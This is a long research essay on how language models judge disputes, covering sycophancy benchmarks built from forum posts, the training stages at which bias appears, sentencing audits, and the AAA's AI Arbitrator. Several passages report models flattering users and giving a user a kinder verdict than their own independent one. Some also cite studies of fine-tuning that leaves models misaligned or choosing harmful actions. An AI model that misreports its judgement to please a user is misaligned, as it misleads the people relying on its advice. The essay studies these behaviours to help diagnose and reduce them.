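The third hypothesis is that models prefer a winner to a compromise. A judge has to state who succeeded on each claim, and researchers who compile cases for prediction often drop the settlements, as Spangher and colleagues did. A model could learn from this that a dispute isn't properly over until someone has ruled on it. However, plenty of published advice favours compromise, including negotiation handbooks and mediators' guides. Models are also trained to be agreeable, which might push them towards splitting the difference even when one side is plainly right. Even the direction of the error is therefore hard to predict.

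Finally, a model might believe whoever tells the story. Most court judgments and forum posts have a single narrator. A reader has good reason to trust a judge who has heard both sides, and people replying on a forum have only the poster's account to go on. Taking the narrator's facts as true would work on both kinds of text but fail when an employee describes a quarrel to a chatbot. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the narrator matters. It reports that shifting a story's perspective flipped 21–27% of models' moral verdicts, compared with 9–12% for changes meant to push the verdict one way. But later training that rewards pleasing the user could produce the same habit, even if every private dispute were public.

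### Why later training might override all this

Fine-tuning and preference training follow pretraining, and some developers also give a model written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A sceptic could reasonably argue that these later stages determine how a model behaves, whatever it absorbed from judgments.

Several of the experiments support the sceptic. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated instructions. At OpenAI, training a misaligned copy of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code brought it almost back to normal. The invented documents about badly behaved AI even seem to have backfired. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, the model pretrained on them chose harmful actions less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text.

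The documents about well-behaved AI had a more lasting effect. After both models had the same later training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues note that the safety examples in their later training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking that the scenarios tested. Later training may correct the behaviour it covers and leave much other behaviour unchanged.

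*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at which of the later stages matters by tracking small models' stances on contested topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning changed the stances early and sometimes by a lot. One model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points when it trained on real chatbot conversations, and by 1 point when it trained on synthetic instructions. The people who compiled the two datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular view on immigration to pass on.

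Preference training on two popular datasets then had little effect on the models' stances, because the better and worse answers in each pair differed much more in style than in values. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, one common training method changed the stances substantially, but another hardly changed them. So preference training could teach a model when to favour a settlement over a ruling, but probably only if the examples contrast the two. AI companies may have much better preference data than the public datasets, but outsiders can't check.

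Written principles avoid some of this difficulty, because a developer can state the right standard without having any confidential cases. "Be fair to both sides" would be too vague, because it doesn't specify what fairness requires when a complaint is unproven. A more specific principle might be that an employer can act on a complaint even if a tribunal would dismiss it. If a model reliably follows such principles, its wrong default does little harm in the situations they cover.

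The sceptic can add that a capable model already knows published cases are unusual, since it has very likely read that most claims settle. This is a strong reply to the worry about ignorance, but a weaker one to the worry about values. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a wrong goal can do more harm if it understands the world better, because it pursues that goal more competently. A model that always advises how to win could use accurate settlement statistics to work out how long the supervisor should hold out.

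The sceptic's case is probably strongest for general chatbots, which get a lot of varied training after reading the judgments. It is weaker for a legal tool made by fine-tuning a finished chatbot on tribunal decisions, because the narrow text comes last. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished models on chemistry answers that people had written for an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted ones did so to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect from harmless human-written text only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. The risk may therefore depend a good deal on the model and on how the developer trains it. A company that fine-tunes on judgments would need to test the finished tool on the kinds of disputes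 that never reach a tribunal.

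## What biases do current models show when they judge disputes?

Researchers have asked models to judge many disputes, mostly quarrels that people posted online and cases that courts had already decided. The results show which way the models lean but seldom why, because commercial models differ in much more than the disputes they were trained on. A bias that seems to come from the lack of private disputes in the training data may have a simpler cause, such as training that rewards pleasing the user.

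### Siding with whoever tells the story

Most tests of how models judge everyday conflicts use posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel they were in and readers decide whether the poster was at fault. Researchers compare the model's answer with the readers' verdict, although the readers, like the model, have heard only the poster's side.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark that uses these posts, measures *social sycophancy*, or protecting the user's self-image when criticism would be fair. Part of it pairs a post from a person whom the forum cleared with one that describes the same quarrel from the other party's side. A model that clears both people has probably given each the answer they hoped for.

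Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of these pairs on four models in May 2026. The models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". Klem and Peters tested each model through its API, which developers use to build their own products, and through its public chat app. The table shows how often each model judged both people "not at fault".

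| Model | Through the API | In the public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

A model that judged each post at random, with even odds, would clear both people in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) without favouring narrators. In the apps, every model except Gemini cleared both more often than that. Klem and Peters don't report how often the models blamed both people. That figure would help show whether the models favour narrators or are merely erratic, because an erratic model would blame both about as often as it cleared both.

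Clearing both people isn't always a contradiction. In one version of a dispute, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. A reasonable person could excuse both the anger and the evening out. The mother also describes the night as "much-needed" in her version, which makes her case a little stronger.

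If the same trained model runs behind the API and the app, missing dispute data can't explain why ChatGPT cleared both people more than twice as often in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, though they could not check this. For DeepSeek, which showed the opposite pattern, they suggest that a Chinese model may put more weight on social harmony. That seems unlikely to explain the difference, because DeepSeek's API and app come from the same Chinese company. Missing data could still explain some of the bias that appears in both the API and app results.

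*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) provides further evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause. It compares a model's independent verdict on a post with the same model's answer to the person who wrote it. The answers to the writer were more agreeable or more non-committal. The opposite change was rare, with two of the models ruling against a writer they had independently cleared in only 4.0% and 3.5% of cases. A model that reaches one verdict and gives the user a kinder one doesn't lack the information to judge the quarrel.

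The tendency to please users only partly explains how models judge disputes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models gave way to moral views close to their own but resisted more distant ones. The more capable models also kept their position when a majority disagreed with them, but gave way when everyone did.

*ELEPHANT* reports that, among writers whom the forum blamed, models were more likely than average to agree with the forum if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the writer if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The forum's own verdicts lean the same way, but less strongly. Sycophancy alone would favour every writer, so the models probably learned this pattern from public text. It is unknown whether HR files would dilute the pattern or contain more of it.

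### When the habit appears in training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which models become sycophantic. They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers release a copy from each stage. Each copy answered 2,000 posts by people whom the forum had blamed. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the post's writer emotionally and whether it accepted the writer's framing of the quarrel without challenge. GPT-4o also scored people's answers to the same posts.

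| | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Validated the writer** | | | | 6.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 6.8% | 61.4% | 51.7% | |
| OLMo 3 | 5.1% | 74.0% | 87.6% | |
| Tülu 3 | 10.3% | 55.6% | 51.1% | |
| **Accepted the writer's framing** | | | | 64.6% |
| SmolLM3 | 83.4% | 89.0% | 90.0% | |
| OLMo 3 | 89.8% | 87.7% | 70.5% | |
| Tülu 3 | 82.3% | 92.5% | 91.0% | |

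The pretrained models validated writers about as rarely as people did, and the rate jumped during fine-tuning. This suggests that models learned to comfort the narrator from the example answers that developers chose. If they had learned it from one-sided stories on the web, the habit should already have been strong after pretraining, when they had read most of those stories.

Many researchers had blamed sycophancy on preference training because they thought human raters reward flattery. In these models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons across three benchmarks. Human raters may still have influenced the models indirectly, because commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote a large share of the fine-tuning examples.

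By contrast, models accepted the writer's framing more than 80% of the time straight after pretraining, well above the human rate. This fits the hypothesis that models learn from public text to believe the narrator. It is probably the best behavioural evidence for a data gap, but it isn't strong, because only 15–45% of the pretrained models' answers to these posts were coherent and relevant. Among those answers, framing acceptance was even higher, at 89–96%, and validation was 14–20%.

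GPT-4o also seems to overcount uncritical acceptance. Klem and Peters had two people check 100 answers from their study. One found uncritical acceptance in 31% of them and the other in 36%, while GPT-4o found it in 53%. GPT-4o scored both models and people, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages. Accepting a story may also be sensible when there is no other evidence.

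The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and they did worse on the paired posts than most of the commercial models. After all their training, they cleared both people in 60.5%, 87.5% and 99.7% of pairs.

### Rules against sympathy

In formal legal cases, at least one model has shown almost the opposite weakness. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was a simulated war crimes appeal with four versions, which paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court ruling that followed or departed from precedent.

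Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas judges in the same experiment responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Students in the experiment resembled GPT-4o. None of the prompts Posner and Saran tried made the model behave more like the judges. They regard the judges' willingness to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome as a strength.

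*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) argues that many legal AI systems are in effect models of judges, because the public datasets consist largely of judgments. The war crimes experiment suggests that a model trained on judges' opinions learns how they justify decisions, which may differ from how they reach them. Opinions contain the reasons judges are willing to publish, and sympathy for a party is rarely among them. The students fit this account too, since law students also learn mainly from published opinions and haven't yet had to decide cases.

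Opening private files would only partly fill this gap in the public record. A grievance decision letter is also written to justify the decision, with a possible tribunal claim in mind. Notes of an employer's private deliberations might be more revealing.

A simpler explanation is that developers train models to follow explicit instructions, and a precedent looks like an instruction. GPT-4o and the students may also have treated the case as an exam question with a right answer. The experiment used one case and a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about current models. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and differed from human judgements. This is another reason for caution about calling models formalists, because a good formalist should at least be consistent.

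GPT-4o's indifference to the defendant doesn't contradict the results from Reddit, because the defendant in the appeal was not the user. Models may be easily swayed by a user's feelings and hardly at all by those of someone the user describes, which would be a problem when only one side of a dispute consults them.

Any biases in these tools may also affect human judges. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, mentions surveys suggesting that most federal judges use AI tools in some capacity.

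### Details that should not affect the result

Another way to test a model is to change one irrelevant detail in a case and see whether its decision changes. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It varied 65 characteristics that should not affect sentencing, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers replaced the text stating each characteristic with alternatives, which produced 177,100 versions of the cases, and tested 16 models on them.

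Changing an irrelevant detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, even with the models set to be as predictable as possible. Some of those changes were random. To find systematic bias, Hu and colleagues compared the sentences a model gave to different versions of the same case, and counted how many of 96 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about five of the 96 significant. The probability of getting k or more by chance is

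P = Σ (from l = k to 96) C(96, l) × 0.05^l × 0.95^(96 − l),

where C(96, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons out of 96. For 12 or more, it is about 0.3%, if the comparisons are independent. By this method, 14 of the 15 models tested at the most predictable setting were biased overall.

The models generally treated women more leniently where a defendant's sex made a significant difference, and tended to punish people from rural areas more harshly where household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased, which suggests they had learned the courts' prejudices as well as sentencing habits. However, details that Chinese judgments usually omit, such as sexual orientation, also affected some models, so part of the bias must have come from other text.

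Prejudice in the models' training text is a more likely cause of these biases than a shortage of private disputes. Adding HR files would help only if the managers who wrote them were fairer than the judges. The audit tested prison sentencing, which is quite different from judging a workplace grievance, and the models' sentences were wrong by an average of 65 months. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and the largest current models might do better, although newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones.

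### Models in the HR department

Tests of models in HR roles mostly concern hiring. A proper test on grievances and disciplinary charges would compare models' judgements with employers' decisions in real cases. Those files and decisions are usually not public, and there may be no published study that makes this comparison.

The nearest evidence is indirect. *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) asked nine models to act as HR managers and assess candidates for software jobs from a completed personality questionnaire. None of the models rejected anyone. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate a "strongly recommend", including one whose answers matched the company's reference key. Seven of the nine models had reservations about that candidate. The study used only one questionnaire and asked each model once, so the result could easily depend on the wording.

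A tendency to be too nice is a more obvious explanation for this than missing records of rejected applicants. The effect of the same tendency in a disciplinary case is hard to predict. A model that avoids judging anyone harshly might be less likely to uphold a dismissal. But if it mainly gives whoever is asking the answer they would like, it might tell an employer that the dismissal was fair.

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) used three models to analyse car insurance and domain-name disputes for a human decision-maker. The models had to name the stronger party, accept or reject each side's demands, and rate each argument as strong or weak. In one case, a vehicle's owner said it was stolen four days after it was insured, but the insurer claimed it had disappeared the day before it was insured. India's National Commission for consumer disputes believed the owner, partly because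 the police had, and the insurer had to pay in full with interest.

Pawar and colleagues allow for mixed results in which each side wins some of its demands. But a test that checks answers against decided cases gives a model no credit for proposing a deal that nobody had demanded. In the insurance case, both sides might have accepted the same sum years earlier, but that sum wouldn't appear in the decision.

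### Do models tell people to fight, settle or make up?

Many people ask chatbots about their quarrels, but no one seems to have measured well how often models recommend each course of action. The available studies measure related things.

One bias is a tendency to avoid direct advice. When Yang and colleagues gave their three models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the fully trained models avoided direct guidance in 87–94% of answers, compared with 19% for people. Klem and Peters tested commercial apps on posts by people the forum had blamed, and the rate ranged from 46% for DeepSeek to 92% for ChatGPT. GPT-4o again did the scoring and again found more avoidance than human checkers did. These results make it doubtful that chatbots often tell people to fight, and the supervisor in Leeds is more likely to get a sympathetic list of options.

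A chatbot could still make her less willing to compromise by persuading her that she is right, even if it never mentions a tribunal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic answers made people in conflicts less willing to repair the relationship. Its material included four disputes from the forum, among them a conflict with extended family and a row over household responsibilities. The forum had blamed all four writers, and GPT-4o had cleared them.

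Employment lawyers who complain that AI gives workers unrealistic hopes may be seeing the same thing. But they see only the disputes that continue, so they wouldn't hear about it if a chatbot talked someone out of a hopeless claim.

If a model undervalues compromise because settlements are missing from its training data, it should do so even when a neutral outsider asks. If the cause is a tendency to please the user, its advice should change with the person asking. In a dispute between a supervisor and her manager, for example, it might urge whichever of them asks to stand firm.

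### Two tests that anyone can run

Readers can check for themselves whether a chatbot favours the person using it. Both tests begin with a neutral account of a dispute. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes how to turn a forum post into one. The writer becomes "Person A" and the others become "Person B", "Person C" and so on. The new version must keep every material fact, add none, and end by asking whether Person A acted wrongly. In the Leeds case, the account would set out the supervisor's illness, the promotion criteria and scores, and what each person said, then ask whether the decision was unfair.

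The *role swap* leaves that account unchanged and adds one line identifying the user. The line is "I am the supervisor" in half of the chats and "I am the manager" in the other half. Only this line differs, so a consistent change in the verdict must come from the user's identity.

The *retelling* changes the account as well as who is asking. The tester writes the account once as the supervisor would and once as the manager would, both in the first person and with the same facts. A change in the verdict then reflects both who is asking and what each narrator emphasises. The pairs in *ELEPHANT* change both at once, so they can't separate the two effects.

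Suppose the tester runs each version 20 times, and the model calls the promotion decision unfair this often (the numbers are invented):

| Version | "Unfair" |
|---|---|
| Neutral account, outsider asks | 10 of 20 |
| Neutral account, supervisor asks | 15 of 20 |
| Neutral account, manager asks | 8 of 20 |
| Supervisor's own telling | 18 of 20 |
| Manager's own telling | 5 of 20 |

The role swap moves the verdict from 40% to 75%, or 35 percentage points. The retelling moves it from 25% to 90%, or 65 points. The parties' choice of words and emphasis therefore adds another 30 points. Missing information about private disputes can't explain the 35-point shift, because the model has the same information in both versions. It might explain some of the additional 30 points, if the model never learned how differently two honest people can describe the same meeting.

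A few precautions make the results more reliable. Each run needs a new chat with the memory feature off, or the model may remember the other side's version. Each test also needs repeating, because a model's answers can vary. When Klem and Peters ran pairs of posts three times, all three results matched in only 91% of cases. The tester should compare verdicts and ignore tone, since an answer can open with sympathy and still find the user at fault. Trying an upset or very confident user also helps, because *SyPS* (2026) warns that a single neutral prompt may understate the problem. One dispute isn't enough to judge a model, and a dozen different ones would give a much better idea.

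To test a model's advice instead of its verdicts, a tester can ask it to choose between pursuing a claim, negotiating a settlement and repairing the relationship. If the model nearly always recommends pursuing a claim when a neutral outsider asks, and an experienced conciliator would disagree, a gap in the training data becomes a more plausible explanation.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

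To show that missing records of private disputes caused a bias, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included those records.

Yang and colleagues' work shows that suitable starting points exist. The developers of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 publish their training data and methods as well as the models, so other researchers can repeat the training with one change. Researchers could save money by continuing to train an existing pretrained copy.

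One model would then train on private records, such as grievance files with their decision letters, reasoned awards, and settlements with notes of the negotiations. The control model would train on the same amount of public dispute text, mainly judgments and forum posts, matched as far as possible for subject, length and quality of writing. Without that match, the first model might improve only because it had trained on more text about disputes. Outcome leakage would need to be removed from both sets. Everything after that, including fine-tuning and preference training, would be the same for both models.

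The researchers would test both models on private disputes from employers whose files neither model had seen. They would run the role swap and the retelling, ask for predictions and advice, and then ask again after supplying facts about how such disputes usually end. A panel including conciliators, employment judges, union officials and HR managers would grade the advice without knowing which model had written it. The results would differ depending on which of the possible causes was responsible.

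| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Missing facts | The private-records model gives better advice, but the control catches up when it gets the facts |
| A wrong standard learned from public cases | The private-records model gives better advice, and the control stays behind even with the facts |
| Fine-tuning that teaches models to please | Both models favour whoever is asking, by about the same amount |

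More than one of these could be true. To measure their separate effects, the researchers could train four models instead of two, half with ordinary fine-tuning and half with a version that leaves out flattering answers. If private records reduced the role-swap effect by 5 points and the cleaner fine-tuning reduced it by 25, developers would know to spend their money on fine-tuning first.

The researchers should also test each model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning might erase the effect of dispute records, as it did with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents on animal welfare. If they tested only the finished models, they could wrongly conclude that the records had taught the models nothing.

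The number of test cases needed is manageable. Klem and Peters calculated that about 800 cases per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 57%. But that figure accounts only for random variation in which disputes are in the test. Two models trained on identical data can also differ because of random choices during training, so each version would need to be trained several times.

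The hardest part would be getting the right records. Employers who volunteer their files may handle grievances better than those who refuse. The employer also writes most of the file, so a model trained on it might learn to favour employers, and a panel of HR managers might mistake that for good judgement. The researchers could reduce this risk by adding the workers' own accounts of the same disputes to the training data. If they found no effect, the result would also be hard to interpret, because a model with 7 billion parameters might not learn everything from the files that a much larger one would.

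## What happens when an institution trains AI on its own confidential decisions?

At least one institution already trains AI on dispute records that outsiders can't read. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private arbitrations, opened its AI Arbitrator to users in November 2025. The system drafts awards in small disputes argued entirely in writing, at first only in construction, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs each one. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes it as the first tool a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards.

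### From filing to signature

Suppose a roofer claims that a general contractor owes her $18,000 for finished work, and their contract sends disputes to the American Arbitration Association. Under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she files a short description of the dispute, the sum she wants and a copy of the arbitration clause online, and pays $2,500. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses, she gets her money back and the case follows the Association's ordinary procedure.

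If he agrees, she has ten business days to send in her argument, her evidence and any law she relies on. He then has ten to answer, and she has ten to reply. The AI Arbitrator writes descriptions of the documents for the parties to correct. It also picks a human arbitrator from the Association's list. The human arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and either side can object to the choice.

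The software then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment. After that, the parties see nothing until the final award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the current web page for the tool, describes the hidden steps. The human arbitrator edits a list of key issues, the AI analyses them, the arbitrator comments on the analyses, and the AI drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve the draft, edit it or rewrite it. Once the arbitrator signs the award, the roofer can ask a court to enforce it. Either side can request the correction of a clerical or arithmetical mistake, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the decision.

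The American Arbitration Association describes the AI's role in different ways. Its web page stresses that only the human decides the case, but under its rules both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". Diana Didia, the executive in charge of its technology, says in the Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that the system performs substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes. Her description fits the steps better than the web page does.

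The process may also take longer than the advertised times. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the Association expected an award in 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 for an ordinary documents-only case. If the roofer and the contractor use all the time the rules allow, the deadlines add up to

10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 45 business days,

or nine weeks. The last five days are for the award, and the total leaves out the stage for comments on the summary. A case can finish in 45 calendar days only if the parties file early.

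### How much anyone knows about its performance

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, four months after its launch, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. In early December 2026, the Association's web page listed 17 arbitrators for these cases but not the number of cases decided.

According to the page, the tool is also 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper than the usual process. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a fact sheet from the month before the launch, gave very similar figures and attributed them to "early testing", so they can't have come from completed live cases. Neither document gives the number of test cases or explains how the Association measured the savings.

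Accuracy is harder to assess than speed. Didia says the American Arbitration Association continuously scores the system's performance and watches for decline, and a video on the Association's *AI Arbitrator* mentions checks for reliability and potential bias. The public pages don't give the scores. One useful test would be to give the AI and a second human arbitrator 100 old case files with the awards hidden, and have each decide every case. If the second arbitrator reached the original result in 80 cases and the AI in 78, the AI would be about as consistent with past awards as another person.

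The American Arbitration Association does publish a list of software faults, in its *Release Notes*. According to the notes, a July 2026 update fixed one fault that had let arbitrators move on to setting the sums before finishing the required review of the key issues, and another that had let the software use an incomplete analysis of an issue. Some faults remained, including one that could make a page wrongly show that the claimant had not submitted a position statement. The notes advise affected users to contact the Association so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything.

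The planned extension to insurance doesn't seem to have happened. In May 2026 the tool accepted construction claims up to $25,000, and National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) named disputes between health insurers and medical providers as the next planned area. By December the Association had opened the tool to commercial cases instead, and its page did not mention insurance.

Using AI more widely requires more training data, which may be difficult to find. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), by the arbitration lawyers Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler, points out that the Association's construction archive is unusual because the parties argued those cases without witnesses. Most other archives contain cases in which part of what persuaded the arbitrator was said in a hearing.

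### What the private awards added

Construction awards give the system examples of small, ordinary disputes that seldom reach a legal database. They may also avoid the bias that editors introduced into the published labour awards, because no editor picks out the interesting ones when an institution trains on every award from a given period.

It isn't clear that the Association did this. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, a collection of comments by Er, Smiley and colleagues (2025), Bates and Torres-Fowler describe the training set as the case files of about 1,400 documents-only matters from a recent two-year period. That sounds close to a complete set, but they don't say whether the Association left any out. Their number is also lower than the Association's "more than 1,500".

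The difference between awards and case files matters more than the hundred or so missing cases. Training a model on awards alone could cause outcome leakage, but a case file also contains what each party submitted before the decision. A developer can pair those submissions with the result, which researchers working from tribunal judgments mostly can't do. If the Association trained on the full files, it avoided one of the worst problems with public proxies.

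The Association says it trained the system on "actual arbitrator reasoning", but the files may contain less reasoning than this implies. Bates and Torres-Fowler describe awards in documents-only cases as "skeletal" compared with fully reasoned ones. A two-sentence award allowing $11,000 of an $18,000 claim shows little about why the arbitrator chose that amount. The experts who labelled the examples may have supplied much of the missing explanation, in which case the system learned partly from their views of what makes a good decision.

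The training set is also small. Suppose that one in 20 of 1,400 cases concerned a leaking roof. There would be 70 of them, and if claimants won half, the margin of error on their win rate would be about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 70) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points either way. The awards could teach the system the usual form of a decision and the common arguments, but they would say little about rare combinations of facts.

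For those it probably has to rely on more general knowledge. According to the fact sheet, the Association trained the tool on its awards, "not generic legal text". But Didia describes a system that uses carefully written prompts and *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and adds them to the model's input. Didia also mentions the need to retest systems when their underlying models are upgraded. A general language model would have been trained on a great deal of generic legal text before the Association supplied any awards. If the AI Arbitrator uses one, the private awards only supplement the public proxies.

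### The cases that settled

Even a complete set of awards leaves out the disputes that ended without one. If the roofer files a claim and a week later the contractor pays her $12,000, the Association has a record of her claim but no award to train the AI on.

This is less of a problem for the AI Arbitrator than it might seem, because the system was trained on cases that didn't settle and drafts awards only in such cases. Its training still doesn't match its use perfectly, because both sides must now opt in. Parties who trust each other enough to agree on an experimental procedure may have milder disputes than most of those in the archive.

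The gap matters more for a second product, the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March for use from June. One party submits its side of a dispute, and the software uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to produce a non-binding simulated decision that no human arbitrator signs. The Association suggests using the simulator to plan a negotiation or decide whether to settle, so many of its users will have disputes that never reach an award.

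If contractors usually settle when they know that site photographs prove the roofer right, most of those strong claims will be missing from the archive. A roofer who hasn't seen the photographs could then enter an accurate account and still get a forecast that is too pessimistic. As with published judgments, adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

The Association is better placed to correct the error than an outside researcher, because it knows which filed cases ended without an award, the type of claim in each and how much the claimant wanted. It could use those records to reweight the awards. It would still know little about the settlement terms, and nothing about disputes that nobody filed.

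A simulation can also be skewed when only one side describes the dispute. The roofer will describe her own work generously, and the contractor would do the same in his own simulation. If both get encouraging results, their expectations of the outcome will be further apart than before, which makes a settlement less likely in Priest and Klein's model. A careful lawyer would run the simulation again with the strongest version of the other side's case.

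### When one institution's habits become the standard

Private data may be just as biased as public data. Omer Er, one of the lawyers in the collection, warns that past awards contain the prejudices of the people who wrote them, and that a system trained on them may suppress arguments that don't appear in them. Daniel Guadalupe, another contributor, asks whether the tool might favour homeowners over contractors because past awards did. That pattern might be justified in a state with a strong consumer protection statute but not in a state without one.

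Suppose a fair award for a certain defect is $10,000, and the Association's arbitrators have awarded from $6,000 to $12,000, with an average of $9,000. A system that always proposes $9,000 would spare some claimants an unluckily low award, but it would also eliminate awards of $10,000 or more, so everyone with that defect would receive $1,000 too little. If the Association later trained on awards the system had drafted, $9,000 would look even better supported.

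Tests against human judgement might not reveal the shortfall. The Association says it benchmarks the drafts to keep them aligned with expert human judgement, and arbitrators from its own construction panel helped test the system. If those arbitrators also think that $9,000 is normal, the system will pass. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) adds that confidential awards may be incomplete or "institutionally curated", which outsiders cannot check. Researchers can at least reread published judgments to find out what is missing.

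The Association replies that participation is voluntary and that the parties can correct the AI's account of their case before anyone decides it. It adds that the human arbitrator is responsible for any error in the award and that a governance committee oversees the system. Didia also argues that people get tired, biased and hurried, whereas the AI reads every line. Bates and Torres-Fowler credit the Association with being open about the model, the data set and its testing.

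These are reasonable answers to the fear of a machine deciding cases alone, though they do less about bias in the archive. The roofer can point out that the summary has the wrong date for her invoice, but without access to many awards she can't tell that roofers with similar invoices have been getting $1,000 too little.

Much then depends on the arbitrator's review, but people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, a habit called *automation bias*. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, also in Er and colleagues' collection, write that arbitrators may save little time if they study all the evidence independently, but are more likely to miss a mistake if they don't.

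Knowing how often arbitrators change the result would help, but a rate of 2% could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that the review is careless. The Association could find out which by putting deliberate errors into practice cases. If arbitrators caught 45 of 50 errors, their approval of other drafts would be better evidence that those drafts were sound.

### Colossus and the insurers' settlements

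Regulators have examined a similar system called Colossus, a program sold by Computer Sciences Corporation that many American car insurers used to value injury claims. An adjuster entered the injuries and the treatment, and the program converted them into a severity score. Each insurer "tuned" the program by setting how much money a given score was worth, based largely on its own past settlements. Claimants couldn't see those settlements, so they couldn't judge whether the resulting values were fair.

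The choice of settlements could change the values considerably. Suppose an insurer has ten recent settlements for similar neck injuries, nine for $10,000 and one for $30,000, for an average of $12,000. If the insurer drops the largest as unusual, the average falls 17% to $10,000. Adjusters then offer about $10,000, most claimants accept, and the new settlements seem to confirm the figure.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Low Ball* (2012) alleged that some insurers had manipulated the tuning in ways like this. By then, state regulators led by New York, Florida, Illinois and Texas had examined how Allstate, one of the program's largest users, managed it, and had objected to inconsistent tuning. In a 2010 settlement, Allstate paid $10 million and agreed to tighten its oversight of the tuning and to tell claimants that it might use the program. The settlement did not establish that Allstate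 had systematically underpaid claimants.

The comparison is limited because Allstate paid the claims and gained from low values, whereas the Association is not a party to its cases. Colossus also learned from settlements, which depend on bargaining power as well as the strength of a claim, while the AI Arbitrator learned from decisions. But in both systems the owner chose which private records would set the standard, and the people affected couldn't check the choice. Colossus's inconsistent tuning came to light because state insurance departments had the power to open an insurer's files, and American arbitral institutions have no equivalent regulator.

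### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act would give regulators a similar power to demand access to the training data of "high-risk" AI, which no party to an AI-assisted arbitration can do. The Act classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if it is meant "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", as Akin quotes. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must meet requirements for training data quality, accuracy, transparency and human oversight. An institution that uses one must monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents.

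The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original date applies unless the postponement became law before then.

A tool that drafts awards fits the definition closely. The Resolution Simulator is a less certain case because its user is a party preparing for a negotiation, not someone deciding the dispute. A purely American construction case would normally fall outside the Act, but it can apply to a developer outside the EU whose system produces results for use there.

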